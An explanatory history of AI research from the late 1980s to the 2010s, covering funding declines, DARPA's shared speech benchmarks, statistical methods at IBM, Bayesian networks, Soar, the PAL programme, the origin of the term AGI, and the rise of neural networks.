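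Attendance at AI conferences is some evidence of a long decline. Haigh reports that combined attendance dropped sharply after a peak in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Some of those who stopped coming were probably not researchers. By 1984 the main American conference had begun to feel like a trade show, and companies had less reason to send staff once sales of expert systems slumped.

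Conferences also became more specialised. Two general meetings had dominated the field in the 1980s, but by the time attendance recovered, researchers were dividing their time among about a dozen conferences, many of them on one area such as robotics, neural networks or computer vision. A vision researcher could therefore reach a large audience without meeting many people who worked on language or planning.

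Universities changed more slowly than companies. Haigh found no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left the field in large numbers. In 1991 the main American computing societies made AI and robotics one of ten subjects that every computer science student should study, although they recommended only nine hours of lectures on it. But AI grants became harder to get, which left fewer opportunities for graduate students and new researchers.

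The National Research Council also counted doctoral dissertations in AI and related fields, but only through 1995. A doctorate takes several years, so many people who finished in the early 1990s had started during the boom. Dissertation counts therefore lag changes in funding, and this one ends too early to measure the full effect of cuts made in the 1990s.

The number of AI patents rose while conference attendance fell. The council found fewer than 20 American patents in AI, expert systems and neural networks in 1988 and more than 120 in 1996. With a wider definition that included "intelligent systems" and "adaptive systems", the number grew from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996. Some of the growth came from inventions that companies could not have patented earlier, because the Patent Office had changed its rules on patents for algorithms.

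Still, companies were finding uses for AI inside ordinary products. In 1993 researchers at Microsoft began Lumiere, a program that tracked what people did with their software and estimated the probability that they needed help and whether they would mind an interruption. Lumiere drew on work that NASA had sponsored when some of the researchers were students at Stanford, and it became the basis of the assistant in Office 97. Office customers were using AI methods but did not think they were buying AI. This kind of growth could add to the number of patents without restoring attendance at AI conferences.

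The Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, is a measure of AI's reputation among computer scientists. After Edward Feigenbaum and Raj Reddy won it in 1994, no one received it for AI until Judea Pearl in 2011. Haigh infers that 16 selection committees in a row found nothing in AI to match the advances in fields such as databases and cryptography.

But Pearl won for methods of probabilistic reasoning he had set out in a 1988 book, and the three neural-network researchers who shared the 2018 award had done some of their important work in the 1980s and 1990s. Researchers were therefore doing valuable work during the gap, but the committees did not yet recognise it.

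### The 1994 report to ARPA

AI researchers had to defend their subject within computer science as well as in Washington. In the early 1990s, nearly 1,000 computer scientists demanded that the National Research Council withdraw and revise its agenda for the discipline, complaining that it ignored AI and other large areas (Kaufman, *NRC Report Sparks Debate Among Computer Scientists*). Grosz (2005), in *Whither AI*, describes 1993 to 1995 as a period of "identity challenges", when AI's leaders needed a plan that most researchers could support and that did not promise too much.

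The American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a meeting in April 1994 to help ARPA, as DARPA was again calling itself, choose an agenda for basic AI research. Steve Cross and Gio Wiederhold, whom the resulting report lists as ARPA observers, had suggested the meeting. The association asked leading researchers for subjects that could produce both major scientific advances and military applications within ten years. Grosz and Davis (1994), in *A Report to ARPA on Twenty-First Century Intelligent Systems*, presented the results as four kinds of system:

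- Simulations with realistic artificial people, which could train emergency managers for disasters such as Hurricane Andrew.
- Information specialists, which could help a rural doctor find treatments for a rare condition.
- Project coaches, which could record why engineers made each decision during a long project, such as the design of an aircraft.
- Robot teams, which could clear mines or fight fires under human supervision.

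Grosz and Davis expected useful but limited versions of the systems within five years and complete ones in ten to twenty. They limited what the systems would have to do, so a project coach, for example, did not need to be an expert itself.

All four kinds of system needed some of the same abilities, such as learning, perception, planning, communication and common-sense reasoning. Grosz and Davis proposed seven areas of more general research to develop these abilities. They also wanted a large store of common-sense knowledge to make programs less brittle.

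The plan resembled Robert Kahn's original proposal for Strategic Computing. A researcher who hoped to build a general machine could have done a lot of useful work under it. But the report did not propose that ARPA fund such a machine, and it justified research on shared abilities by the applications they would make possible.

Grosz and Davis also pointed to past returns. AI planning methods had contributed to DART, a system the US military used to plan the movement of troops and supplies before the 1991 Gulf War. They quoted Vic Reis, a former ARPA director, as saying that DART had justified the agency's entire investment in AI. They gave no calculation to support this, and DART's success was weak evidence of the value of ARPA's work on robots or speech.

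They also argued that efforts to support AI research had led to time-sharing, compilers and other important advances in computing. David Waltz made a similar case for federal funding in an essay also called *Artificial Intelligence*. This is a good reason to fund ambitious computing projects, but it would apply equally to a difficult project outside AI. Grosz and Davis's comparison with computer networks was more specific to long-term research. The government had begun to support networks in 1969, and 25 years later they were becoming central to the economy. Grosz and Davis asked what ARPA could fund in 1994 that would look like a wise investment in 2019.

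Because the researchers were writing for a military sponsor, their report is better evidence of what they thought ARPA would pay for than of what they most wanted to study. Its effect on funding is unknown. The council gives DARPA's information sciences budget only for 1991 and 1996, so the budget could have declined steadily or been cut deeply and then partly recovered.

### Total funding, basic research and general goals

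Total American funding for AI may well have fallen in the 1990s, but the available figures cannot prove it. DARPA spent $187 million on AI in 1988. In the mid-1990s, its information sciences budget and its Intelligent Systems and Software programme together came to about $82 million, some of which was not for AI. To match its 1988 spending, DARPA would have needed to spend more than $100 million a year on AI through other programmes. This is possible, since it spread its AI money across several programmes, but the National Research Council does not identify spending on that scale. Other federal agencies, which spent $87 million on AI in 1988, could also have made up some of the difference.

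The evidence that basic AI research lost funding is stronger for DARPA. The figures do not establish a fall across the whole government, because agencies outside the Defense Department nearly tripled their spending on basic AI research between 1984 and 1988, from $12 million to $35 million. By 1988 they were spending almost as much as DARPA. If they continued to increase their support, they could have replaced the money DARPA cut, though probably not the freedom its early contracts had allowed.

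None of these budgets had a category for general-intelligence research, so the evidence for its decline comes from what researchers proposed and what funders asked them to build. Rodney Brooks, who later directed MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1991 that "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more" (quoted in Haigh). He thought researchers had retreated into specialised subproblems. Brooks had a reason to exaggerate, because he was promoting his own approach to robotics, but DARPA's programmes and the 1994 report fit his description.

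A larger AI budget in the 1990s would probably not have reversed the decline of general-intelligence work. As in the 1980s boom, most of the money would have gone to narrow AI unless funders had set some aside for researchers working on general intelligence.

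## How shared tests and statistical methods changed research goals

In the 1960s ARPA picked a few laboratories and let them choose their own problems. From the mid-1980s DARPA increasingly chose the problem and compared how well the laboratories' programs solved it. It used shared evaluations, now usually called benchmarks, in which every group runs its system on the same task and data and gets a score. These tests rewarded steady improvement on one task, and the methods that did best often came from statistics rather than the hand-written rules of symbolic AI.

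### A speech test, step by step

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a study of how benchmarks support scientific claims, traces many of their principles to Bill Highleyman's 1959 doctoral thesis on recognising handwritten characters. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) credit Allen Sears, a programme manager with a small budget for speech recognition, with introducing benchmarks at DARPA. In 1985 Sears proposed a competition to transcribe recordings that the programs had not processed before. The winner would get the grant, and every group would have to share its methods. DARPA could then see immediately what its funding had produced.

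The speech programme of the 1970s had ended in arguments over scoring, so this time DARPA and the researchers agreed on the rules beforehand. The National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, helped run the tests. Pallett's *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* describes the Bureau's procedure for June 1988.

The task was to transcribe questions and commands about naval ships, using a vocabulary of 991 words. *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009) gives the example "How many ships were in Galveston May 3rd?" The Bureau selected 300 unused sentences, 25 from each of 12 speakers, and sent the recordings to the laboratories. For systems meant to recognise any speaker, researchers agreed on a standard set of training recordings by 72 other people.

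Each laboratory ran its system at least twice. In one run, any word could follow any other. In another, the system could use a list of permitted word pairs, which made the task about as hard as choosing among 60 words at each point. The laboratories scored the results with the Bureau's software and gave the Bureau their output for further analysis. Spelling also needed a rule, because BBN's system treated "San Diego" as two words and the official vocabulary treated it as one.

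The main measure was the word error rate:

(substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ number of words in the correct transcript

Suppose someone says "list all the ships that were in Galveston in May" and the program writes "list all ships that were not in Galveston in March". The program has deleted "the", inserted "not" and substituted "March" for "May". Three errors in a ten-word sentence give a word error rate of 30 per cent. The program got eight of the ten words right, but the inserted word also counts as an error.

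The three errors count equally, although only two of them matter to the person asking. Leaving out "the" doesn't change the meaning of the request, but the error involving "not" turns it into a request for the wrong ships. Pallett reports that missing "the"s made up a large share of the best systems' errors and usually left the meaning intact. Laboratories could report such errors separately but had to include them in the main score.

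The software could also misclassify errors when a system did very badly, because it treated a deletion and an insertion as one substitution wherever it could. Melvyn Hunt, a researcher in Ottawa, simulated a system that recognised only about a fifth of the words. Its true deletion rate was 26.9 per cent, but this scoring method gave 0.16 per cent. For a system that recognised 96 per cent of the words, the estimates were almost exact.

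### Comparing results and copying the winner

The Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes the recordings, lists seven main tests on the naval task from March 1987 to September 1992. Repeating the task let DARPA track progress as well as compare laboratories. *The SPHINX speech recognition system* (Lee, Hon and colleagues, 1989) reported that Carnegie Mellon's program reached 96 per cent word accuracy with a grammar and 82 per cent without one.

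When scores became high, programme managers set harder tasks. From about 1992 the tests used newswire stories read aloud, and later tests used radio and television news, which could include music, background noise and unscripted speech. According to *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*, the lowest error rate in a 1995 trial with a radio business programme was 27 per cent. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) gives the lowest rate for broadcast news as 13.5 per cent, down from 16.2 per cent a year earlier. The material changed between tests, so these figures are only a rough measure of progress.

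The National Research Council found that the regular evaluations led every participant to adopt the most successful techniques quickly. The techniques also moved quickly into products. Groups without DARPA contracts took part too, including AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI. In the 1998 broadcast test, the differences between the systems from IBM, LIMSI and Cambridge were not statistically significant. This result is consistent with groups copying one another, although different methods can also produce similar scores.

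BBN and Carnegie Mellon took different tests in the first contest, in 1987, so the comparison was weaker than Koch and Peterson's account suggests. They describe a surprise victory for statistics, in which BBN's statistical system narrowly beat Carnegie Mellon's rule-based one. According to Pallett's record, BBN's main test in March used 100 sentences from four speakers, and its system had been adapted to individual voices. About a month later, Carnegie Mellon used a different 100 sentences from ten speakers to test recognition of unfamiliar voices. The laboratories shared some test material in October, but the Bureau did not set one collection of sentences for both kinds of system until June 1988. By then Carnegie Mellon had its own successful statistical system, Sphinx.

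The National Research Council also thought the tests may have narrowed the range of approaches researchers tried. A laboratory could expect a respectable score by copying last year's winner, but might do worse for years if it started afresh. According to the council, critics saw the narrowing as a symptom of a shift in DARPA's philosophy toward less emphasis on basic research.

The evidence for narrowing in the 1990s is mixed. Koch and Peterson analysed 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018, and found that several families of statistical methods competed until about 2012. One reason was that researchers did not yet judge programs by accuracy alone. The first editor of the main machine-learning journal also asked for theoretical and psychological evaluations, and many papers plotted how much data a program needed to reach a given accuracy. The tests therefore narrowed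 researchers' goals sooner than their methods.

### Why general programs did badly

Suppose one program can only transcribe speech, with a 10 per cent error rate. Another has a 20 per cent error rate but can also answer questions about the speech and plan a journey. A transcription test would rank the first program higher. If DARPA also held contests in question answering and planning, the general program could lose each contest to a different specialized program, even though none of those programs could do all three tasks.

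A funder could have tested generality by scoring each program on many tasks, including some its builders had not prepared for. But someone would have had to choose the tasks and decide how much each should count. The National Research Council notes that AI researchers often describe their goals in ordinary language, such as making a machine that thinks or learns, which makes performance hard to measure. Transcription was much easier to test because people could agree on the correct words.

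Grant conditions made this disadvantage matter more. Senior language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered DARPA's earlier support as "patient money". At that time, researchers judged one another's demonstrations informally, in a community small enough that everyone knew each other. One interviewee said that after Anthony Tether became DARPA's director in 2001, the agency wanted to run its metrics every year. A group working on speech could show a lower error rate, but a group building a general program might have nothing to report for several years.

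### Hidden Markov models at IBM

The statistical approach to speech that did well in DARPA's tests owed much to IBM, which set up a research group on continuous speech in 1972. Jelinek, who led the group from that summer, recalls that IBM feared customers would eventually have all the computing power they needed, and thought speech recognition would give them a reason to buy more.

Jelinek had trained in information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. His group treated the speaker's words as a message and the recorded sound as a distorted version of it. The program looked for the words W that were most probable given the sound A. These are the words for which this product is largest:

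P(A | W) × P(W)

The first term is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound. IBM estimated it with a program component it called the acoustic model. The second term is the probability that someone would say those words at all, which the language model estimated.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a speaker says "how many" and then a word that could be "ships" or "chips". The sound fits "chips" slightly better, with a probability of 0.03 against 0.02 for "ships". But in naval messages, the probability that the word after "how many" is "ships" is 0.05, against only 0.001 for "chips". The program multiplies the two probabilities for each word and gets 0.001 for "ships" and 0.00003 for "chips", so it writes "ships" without needing a rule about what navies own.

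IBM's acoustic model used hidden Markov models, which represent a word as a chain of states that roughly correspond to its successive sounds. Each model has probabilities for moving between states and for the signals that result. The states are "hidden" because the computer can measure only the signal and must infer the states from it. IBM's program reduced speech to 100 symbols a second, each from a set of 200, and estimated the probabilities from recordings.

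For the language model, IBM's group counted sequences of three words. If "how many" occurs 1,000 times in a collection of text and "ships" comes next 50 times, the estimated probability of "ships" after "how many" is 5 per cent. Many valid sequences never occur in the collection, and a simple count gives them a probability of zero, so the program could never recognise them. To solve this, the group combined the counts for three words with counts for pairs and single words.

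This required a lot of text, which was scarce before the web. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that IBM's best source was 100 million words of legal documents it had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust cases. By 1984 the group had a system with a 5,000-word vocabulary for people who paused between words. Jelinek recalls that it worked in essentially real time, while Haigh writes that a mainframe needed all night to process a sentence. Jelinek's account is more likely to be right about the finished system, since his group had promised IBM's managers real-time performance by 1984.

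IBM's success challenged the belief that a program must know about the world to process language. Researchers had long defended that belief with the sentences "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana." They argued that a program could tell where "flies" was a verb only if it knew that fruit flies exist and "time flies" do not. A statistical program can often tell from how frequently words appear together in a large collection of text. According to Haigh, statistical parsing had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream language research by about 1992.

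### Bayesian networks and rational agents

Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, brought probability into a different part of AI, reasoning from evidence. Early AI systems mostly treated statements as true or false. Some expert systems attached degrees of confidence to their conclusions, but they calculated these using rules that Haigh describes as arbitrary. In *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988), Pearl set out a better method, based on Bayesian networks.

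A Bayesian network is a diagram of which facts directly influence which others, with probabilities for each influence. Suppose grass is wet exactly when it has rained or a sprinkler has run. Rain has a probability of 20 per cent and the sprinkler, independently, 10 per cent. The chance of at least one is 28 per cent, so when someone finds wet grass, the probability of rain rises to 20/28, or about 71 per cent. If they then learn that the sprinkler ran, the probability of rain falls back to 20 per cent, because the sprinkler already explains the water. A simple rule such as "if the grass is wet, it has probably rained" does not allow for this correction.

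The diagram also reduces the number of probabilities needed. A full table of probabilities for 20 yes-or-no facts has 2<sup>20</sup> entries, or about a million. If each fact depends directly on at most three others, a network needs at most 160 probabilities. Calculations can still become very difficult in large networks, but a specialist can at least write the network down.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig gave probability a prominent place in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), which became the standard undergraduate textbook. They organised the subject around the agent, which they defined as anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, so even a thermostat is a very simple agent. An ideal rational agent chooses the action with the best expected result, given what it knows.

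A delivery robot, for example, might choose between a long corridor that always takes five minutes and a short one that takes two minutes if it is clear and ten if it is blocked. If the short corridor is blocked 30 per cent of the time, the expected journey takes 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 minutes. To minimise its average journey time, the robot should take the short corridor. The same reasoning applies to a program that trades shares or treats patients, if someone can say which results are better.

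This definition of intelligence was as general as the Dartmouth proposal's, but it did not require a machine to think as people do. It also brought AI closer to economics and operations research, which already studied how to make the best choice under uncertainty. Researchers could use the definition without trying to build a general machine, because a program that chose well in one small setting was also a rational agent. Students therefore still learned the general goal as part of the theory, but most of the systems they later built were narrow.

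### Software agents and the Semantic Web

Histories that go straight from expert systems to machine learning tend to leave out two lines of work that took up ideas about agents and knowledge. In the 1990s, as people began to do business over computer networks, researchers and companies imagined software agents that would search them for information or bargains on a user's behalf. Haigh notes that a similar idea of a personal assistant guided the design of early handheld devices such as Apple's Newton.

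An agent of this kind had trouble with ordinary web pages, which were written for people. A clinic's page might list "Tues 2–5" beside a doctor's name, which a patient would recognise as opening hours but a program might not. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, proposed a Semantic Web in which pages would also carry labels and logical statements for programs to use. In 2000, DARPA began funding the DARPA Agent Markup Language for this purpose, with James Hendler as programme manager. The work contributed to OWL, a language for describing concepts and their relationships that the web's main standards body adopted in 2004.

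Like Cyc, the Semantic Web aimed to give programs explicit knowledge about many subjects. But Lenat's own team wrote Cyc's knowledge, while the Semantic Web depended on the owners of millions of pages to describe their contents in compatible ways. Its success also depended on how widely people used it, which a contest between laboratories could not easily measure. In funding it, DARPA was still paying for broad, symbolic work after shared tests had become common, though it justified the work by the services that software agents could provide.

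### A retreat or a better science

In 1991 Rodney Brooks called the field's turn to narrow work "a retreat into specialized subproblems". Koch and Peterson's work supports the view that funders drove this retreat. Under the new system DARPA chose the problems, divided them into tasks and decided what counted as success. Researchers who might have tried to build a general intelligence instead worked as engineers to improve a score. Mark Liberman, a linguist who had worked at Bell Labs, recalled a colleague's complaint that formal evaluation was "like being in first grade again".

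The score could also improve without progress towards the original goal. A program with a lower word error rate does not necessarily understand more of what it transcribes. Pearl has made a similar criticism of modern machine learning, which he describes as fitting curves to data. His own networks can show the causes and evidence behind a conclusion, but a test of accuracy alone does not measure this ability.

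One argument for shared tests is that they let people who disagreed about theory agree on which program worked better. Before the tests, AI's leading groups had disagreed for decades about what intelligence was and had few ways to settle the matter. John McCarthy admitted that he and his colleagues tended to build "separate empires" and did not talk to one another enough. Shared tests also made it harder for a laboratory to win support with a carefully chosen demonstration, as many had done before.

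Some of what researchers built for narrow tasks later became useful for general ones. IBM's language model estimated which word would come next so that a program could transcribe speech. Today's large language models also learn to predict text, but they use neural networks and far more data. They can write programs, answer questions and solve mathematical problems. The name "language model" also comes from Jelinek's group. A researcher in 1990 who wanted a general machine might have contributed more by improving next-word prediction than by designing another general problem solver.

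This is a good argument that narrow work was valuable, but it does not show that researchers had to abandon general work. IBM developed its language model before DARPA's shared tests began, so the method did not depend on them. Most speech researchers in the 1980s were not trying to build parts for a general system. The National Research Council drew a different lesson from speech recognition. It concluded that funders should support competing approaches, because nobody could have predicted that methods from outside mainstream AI would win.

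### Pressure and choice

IBM's work is the best evidence that researchers did not adopt statistics merely to please DARPA. IBM attended DARPA's speech meetings in the 1970s, but it did not compete in the programme and paid for its own group. Jelinek and his colleagues chose probability because it suited their training and produced better results. By 1987 Jelinek was trying to influence DARPA. He visited the head of its computing office to explain why American researchers needed a large shared collection of text, and the discussions that followed led to the Linguistic Data Consortium.

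But IBM had ties to government research. The National Research Council credits early theory on hidden Markov models to researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a centre that works for the US government. James and Janet Baker, who had used the models in DRAGON at Carnegie Mellon under DARPA's 1970s programme, later joined IBM. The company took part in DARPA's speech work after the agency resumed large-scale funding in 1984. IBM's example is also weak evidence of what researchers would have done without a sponsor, because the company wanted a product and had chosen a narrow task from the start.

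Other researchers changed their minds about method for scientific reasons. Eugene Charniak, a language researcher at Brown University, said that he and many others had followed a "false track" in believing that the mathematics of language was based on logic (Brown University, *Charniak gets lifetime award*, 2011). He said this long after statistical methods had become dominant, so his remark is better evidence of what he came to believe than of why he first changed course. Demand for better tests also came from inside the field. McCarthy, who had defended general research against Lighthill, called for more rigorous evaluation in his 1984 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence.

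The evidence of pressure is stronger for the choice of tasks. DARPA decided that laboratories should transcribe first questions about ships and later broadcast news, and a group that preferred to work on general reasoning could not compete for the prize. But the shared tests cannot have caused most of the retreat that Brooks described. Feigenbaum had argued for specialised programs in 1968, and the new speech tests had been running for only four years when Brooks published his complaint. The tests gave researchers who had already turned to narrow problems a reason to keep working on them.

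## How general-intelligence research survived and regained funding

General-intelligence research never stopped completely. A few groups continued it through the 1990s, and DARPA returned to a version of the goal in 2002. But today's general models owe more to neural networks, which most AI researchers had dismissed after 1969. For decades, the organisations that supported neural networks often wanted them for narrow tasks such as reading postcodes.

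### Soar

Allen Newell kept looking for general methods after the General Problem Solver. In 1982 he, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom created the first version of Soar, a cognitive architecture, which is a fixed arrangement of memories and procedures meant to support thinking about any subject. *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019) reports that they wanted to explore what general intelligence requires. According to *Score* (2023), Soar began at Carnegie Mellon, and Laird and Rosenbloom later continued the work at the University of Michigan and the University of Southern California.

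Soar keeps its rules in long-term memory and a description of the current situation in working memory. Like GPS, it solves problems by applying operators, which change one situation into another. It chooses operators in a repeated decision cycle, which *NL2GenSym* (2025) explains with a puzzle about measuring water in jugs.

In one version of the puzzle, Soar has to measure four litres with a five-litre jug and a three-litre jug. Suppose it has already filled the larger jug, poured three litres into the smaller one and emptied the smaller one. The larger jug now holds two litres. The next cycle has five phases:

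1. **Input.** Soar reads the contents of the jugs.
2. **Elaboration.** Its rules add useful facts, such as how much space each jug has, and propose every possible operator. Soar can fill the larger jug, fill the smaller jug, empty the larger jug, or pour the two litres into the smaller jug.
3. **Decision.** Soar has no reason to prefer any of the four, so it reaches an impasse. It sets up a smaller problem, which is to choose among them, and runs the same cycle on that. It tries each operator on a copy of the situation and finds that three of them lead back to an earlier position. If its builders have given it a rule against repeating positions, it chooses to pour.
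4. **Application.** Soar carries out the operator in working memory, so the smaller jug now holds two litres.
5. **Output.** It sends the command to whatever controls the jugs.

Soar solves the puzzle in two more moves. It fills the larger jug and then tops up the smaller one from it. The smaller jug has room for only one more litre, so four litres remain in the larger jug.

Like GPS, Soar turns obstacles into smaller problems, but it does so whenever it reaches an impasse, meaning it can't determine its next step. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) lists ties, conflicts, rejected operators and missing choices as causes. According to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), once Soar resolves an impasse, it deletes the smaller problem and saves the answer as a new rule, a process called chunking. Soar can then choose immediately the next time it meets the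 same situation.

Soar's builders still had to describe each subject to it. In *Flexibly Instructable Agents*, a 1995 paper on Soar, the knowledge needed to pick up a block includes the fact that the action is finished when the arm is raised and holding the block. Soar could learn from its own reasoning, but, like GPS, it first needed someone to give it operators to reason about.

Many other groups designed cognitive architectures, and one survey catalogued 84 of them. Voss and Jovanović write in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) that none of these projects had shown enough commercial promise to attract much funding or wide use.

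### Nilsson's two proposals

In his 1995 article *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson described AI's shift to specialised "performance programs" and predicted that it would reverse. He thought AI was beginning to move towards programs with general, humanlike competence that would use specialised programs as tools, much as people do. Edward Feigenbaum's group had imagined something similar in its "big switch", which would select the right specialised program for each problem. If Nilsson was right, 20 years of narrow work had produced useful tools for a general program that researchers still had to build.

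Ten years later, in an article called "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", Nilsson suggested replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test" (quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*). To pass, AI programs would have to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the fraction of jobs they could do would measure AI's progress. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) points out that Nilsson later required only the potential to automate a job completely, so a job would count even if employers still hired people for it.

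Nilsson's employment test rewards breadth, unlike DARPA's speech contests. If the test covered 100 jobs, a program that could do 20 of them adequately would score 20 per cent, while the best transcription program might score 1 per cent. But 100 programs, each limited to one job, could together score 100 per cent even though none of them was general. The test is therefore a better measure of what AI as a whole can do than of whether any one machine is generally intelligent.

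### DARPA's cognitive systems

DARPA's computing office became interested in broader systems again in 2002, under a new director, Ronald Brachman. In *Systems That Know What They're Doing*, a speech to a DARPA conference that year, he proposed computers that could reason, learn and respond intelligently to things they had never encountered.

Brachman and his deputy, Zachary Lemnios, gave a practical reason for this in an article reposted on service-science.info as *Cognitive Systems*. Cheap processors and memory, they wrote, had led engineers to build systems so complicated that people could hardly understand or maintain them. A computer that understood its own task could explain what it was doing, recover from mistakes and maintain itself. They admitted that many of these goals were familiar, but thought the chances were better this time because of faster hardware, advances in neuroscience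 and successful uses of AI in space missions and speech recognition.

The main programme was the Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL), which began in 2003. Its researchers tried to build an office assistant that could manage email, arrange meetings, prepare documents and learn its user's habits. SRI led one team, whose system was called CALO, and Carnegie Mellon at first led the other. Brachman, Gunning and Burke call PAL a "massive" effort in *DARPA's Impact on AI* (2020) but do not give its budget. Adam Cheyer, the chief architect of SRI's team, wrote that CALO involved more than 400 researchers from more than 25 universities.

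DARPA tested the assistants every year and could end the work if they did badly. It measured how much each system improved after a week of learning, so a team could not succeed only by programming good answers in advance. Brachman, Gunning and Burke report that the tests were often frustrating and sometimes counterproductive, but also led to new ideas. SRI later developed a much simpler assistant from this work and formed a company, Siri, to sell it. Apple bought the company and included Siri in the iPhone 4S in 2011.

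DARPA also used prizes to encourage researchers to combine several abilities in one machine. In 2004 it offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. None of the 15 finalists got further than nine miles. Stanford won $2 million the next year, when several vehicles finished a 132-mile course. In 2007 DARPA paid $3.5 million to the top three teams in a race through city traffic. As in the speech tests, every team faced the same task, but here a vehicle had to see, plan and steer well enough to finish.

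Brachman, Gunning and Burke, who had all managed DARPA programmes, present this work as part of the agency's "persistent long-term support" for general intelligence. Their own history shows that the support was intermittent, with long gaps after Shakey and the autonomous land vehicle. PAL was narrower than the Dartmouth proposal because its builders wanted an assistant for offices and military commanders. But it restored funding for work on combining abilities, which few university groups could have afforded alone.

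### The name AGI

Other researchers wanted to return more explicitly to the field's original goal. Voss and Jovanović recount that by 2001 several had independently decided the time was right, and they agreed to write a book together. In 2002 three of them, Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and Peter Voss himself, chose the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for its title. The book appeared in 2007, and the first annual AGI conference met in Memphis in 2008.

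The new name was useful because "artificial intelligence" had come to mean mostly narrow systems, but it did not settle how to recognise a general one. AGI researchers who later tried to draw up a common roadmap thought detailed measures of general intelligence were impractical and took Nilsson's employment test as a high-level goal. The Foresight Institute also describes the Wozniak test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a randomly chosen home.

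AGI remained a small specialty. Voss and Jovanović estimate that even in 2023, only a "tiny number" of the tens of thousands of AI researchers were working on it directly. They count only work that belongs to a detailed plan for building AGI, and they exclude the research behind ChatGPT. Voss also runs a company that takes a different approach from that research. But in the early 2000s, when no large company had adopted the goal of building AGI, even a broader count would probably have been small.

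### Neural networks outside AI

Neural networks are as old as AI. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt used US Navy money to build the Mark I Perceptron, which learned to recognise simple images. Haigh describes it in Communications of the ACM as a crude 400-pixel camera connected to eight outputs through 512 adjustable weights. A weight sets how strongly one part of the network affects another, and the machine changed its weights during training to improve its answers.

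Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that a network with only one layer of weights could not do some simple tasks. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, gives a standard example, which is to decide whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Such a network adds the weights of the inputs that are on and switches its output on if the total is above a threshold. If the weights are a and b and the threshold is t, the network has to meet four conditions:

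- With both inputs off, the output is off, so 0 ≤ t.
- With only one input on, the output is on, so a > t.
- With only the other on, the output is on, so b > t.
- With both inputs on, the output is off, so a + b ≤ t.

These conditions contradict one another, so no choice of weights can work. If a and b are each greater than t, their sum is greater than 2t, and therefore greater than t, because t is not negative.

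Adding a layer between the inputs and the output solves the problem. One unit in this "hidden" layer can detect whether at least one input is on, and another can detect whether both are. The output then switches on if the first unit is on and the second is off. The extra layer made training harder, because a wrong answer could come from any of the weights in either layer, and researchers needed a way to work out which to change.

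By then neural networks had almost disappeared from mainstream AI. Patrick Winston's 1977 textbook, the most widely used of its time, did not mention them, although Winston specialised in machine learning and computer vision. Haigh attributes the change partly to Newell and Herbert Simon, who had persuaded the field that brains and computers both work by processing symbols; Rosenblatt had died and could not respond.

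The research continued in other departments. Engineers worked on pattern recognition, long a largely separate field. Psychologists and neuroscientists used neural networks to model the brain. In 1986 the psychologist David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential account of backpropagation, a method for training networks with hidden layers. Hinton had studied AI at Edinburgh, the university at the centre of the Lighthill controversy.

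Backpropagation runs an example through the network and measures the error in the output. It then works backwards to calculate how much a small change in each weight would affect that error. Suppose that raising a weight by 0.01 would raise a hidden unit's activity by 0.02, and that the error rises by 3 for every increase of 1 in that activity. Raising the weight would then add 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 to the error, so the program lowers the weight slightly. It adjusts every weight this way and repeats the process over many examples.

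Hinton soon left Carnegie Mellon for the University of Toronto, partly because he objected to American computer scientists' work on the "Star Wars" missile defence programme. Military funding, which had built AI's leading American laboratories, had helped to drive him away. Canada became the centre of what he called deep learning, which uses networks with many hidden layers. Yoshua Bengio led another group in Montreal, and others worked in New York and Switzerland.

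Practical uses also helped neural-network research survive. From the mid-1980s, Bell Labs trained networks to read handwritten digits, using examples from the US Postal Service, which wanted to sort mail by machine. NCR put the technology into its cheque readers in 1996. In 2009, Hinton and two students took months to match a Microsoft speech system that had taken more than a decade to develop.

The clearest demonstration came in 2012, when Hinton, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a network called AlexNet in a contest to identify objects in photographs. It easily beat programs whose builders had refined specialised methods for years. This shared test on a narrow task helped establish the approach that later produced general models.

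### From narrow tasks to general models

Bell Labs used neural networks to read digits and Microsoft used them to transcribe speech. Neither had to write rules about digits or sounds, because the networks learned from examples. Feigenbaum's group had to write new rules when it moved from ketones to amines, whereas a group using neural networks could often train a similar network on new data. Researchers still had to choose a suitable arrangement of units for each kind of data, but they could reuse much of the method.

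Researchers could then use text to train one network on many subjects at once. A language model learns to predict the next word, and its training data may include chemistry papers, legal judgments, computer programs and recipes. Doing a calculation helps the model predict its last line, and working out what a program does helps it predict what the program will print. A model that gets better at prediction can therefore pick up many other abilities without separate training for each one.

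The work drew on techniques from machine translation, which lost its American funding after the 1966 ALPAC report. Haigh reports in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM, that translation research inspired the attention mechanism, which lets a network concentrate on the most relevant parts of a text. In 2017 researchers at Google built a design called the transformer around this mechanism. Haigh explains that the transformer made it easier to spread training across many processors. A company could train one model on a huge collection of text and then use it for many purposes.

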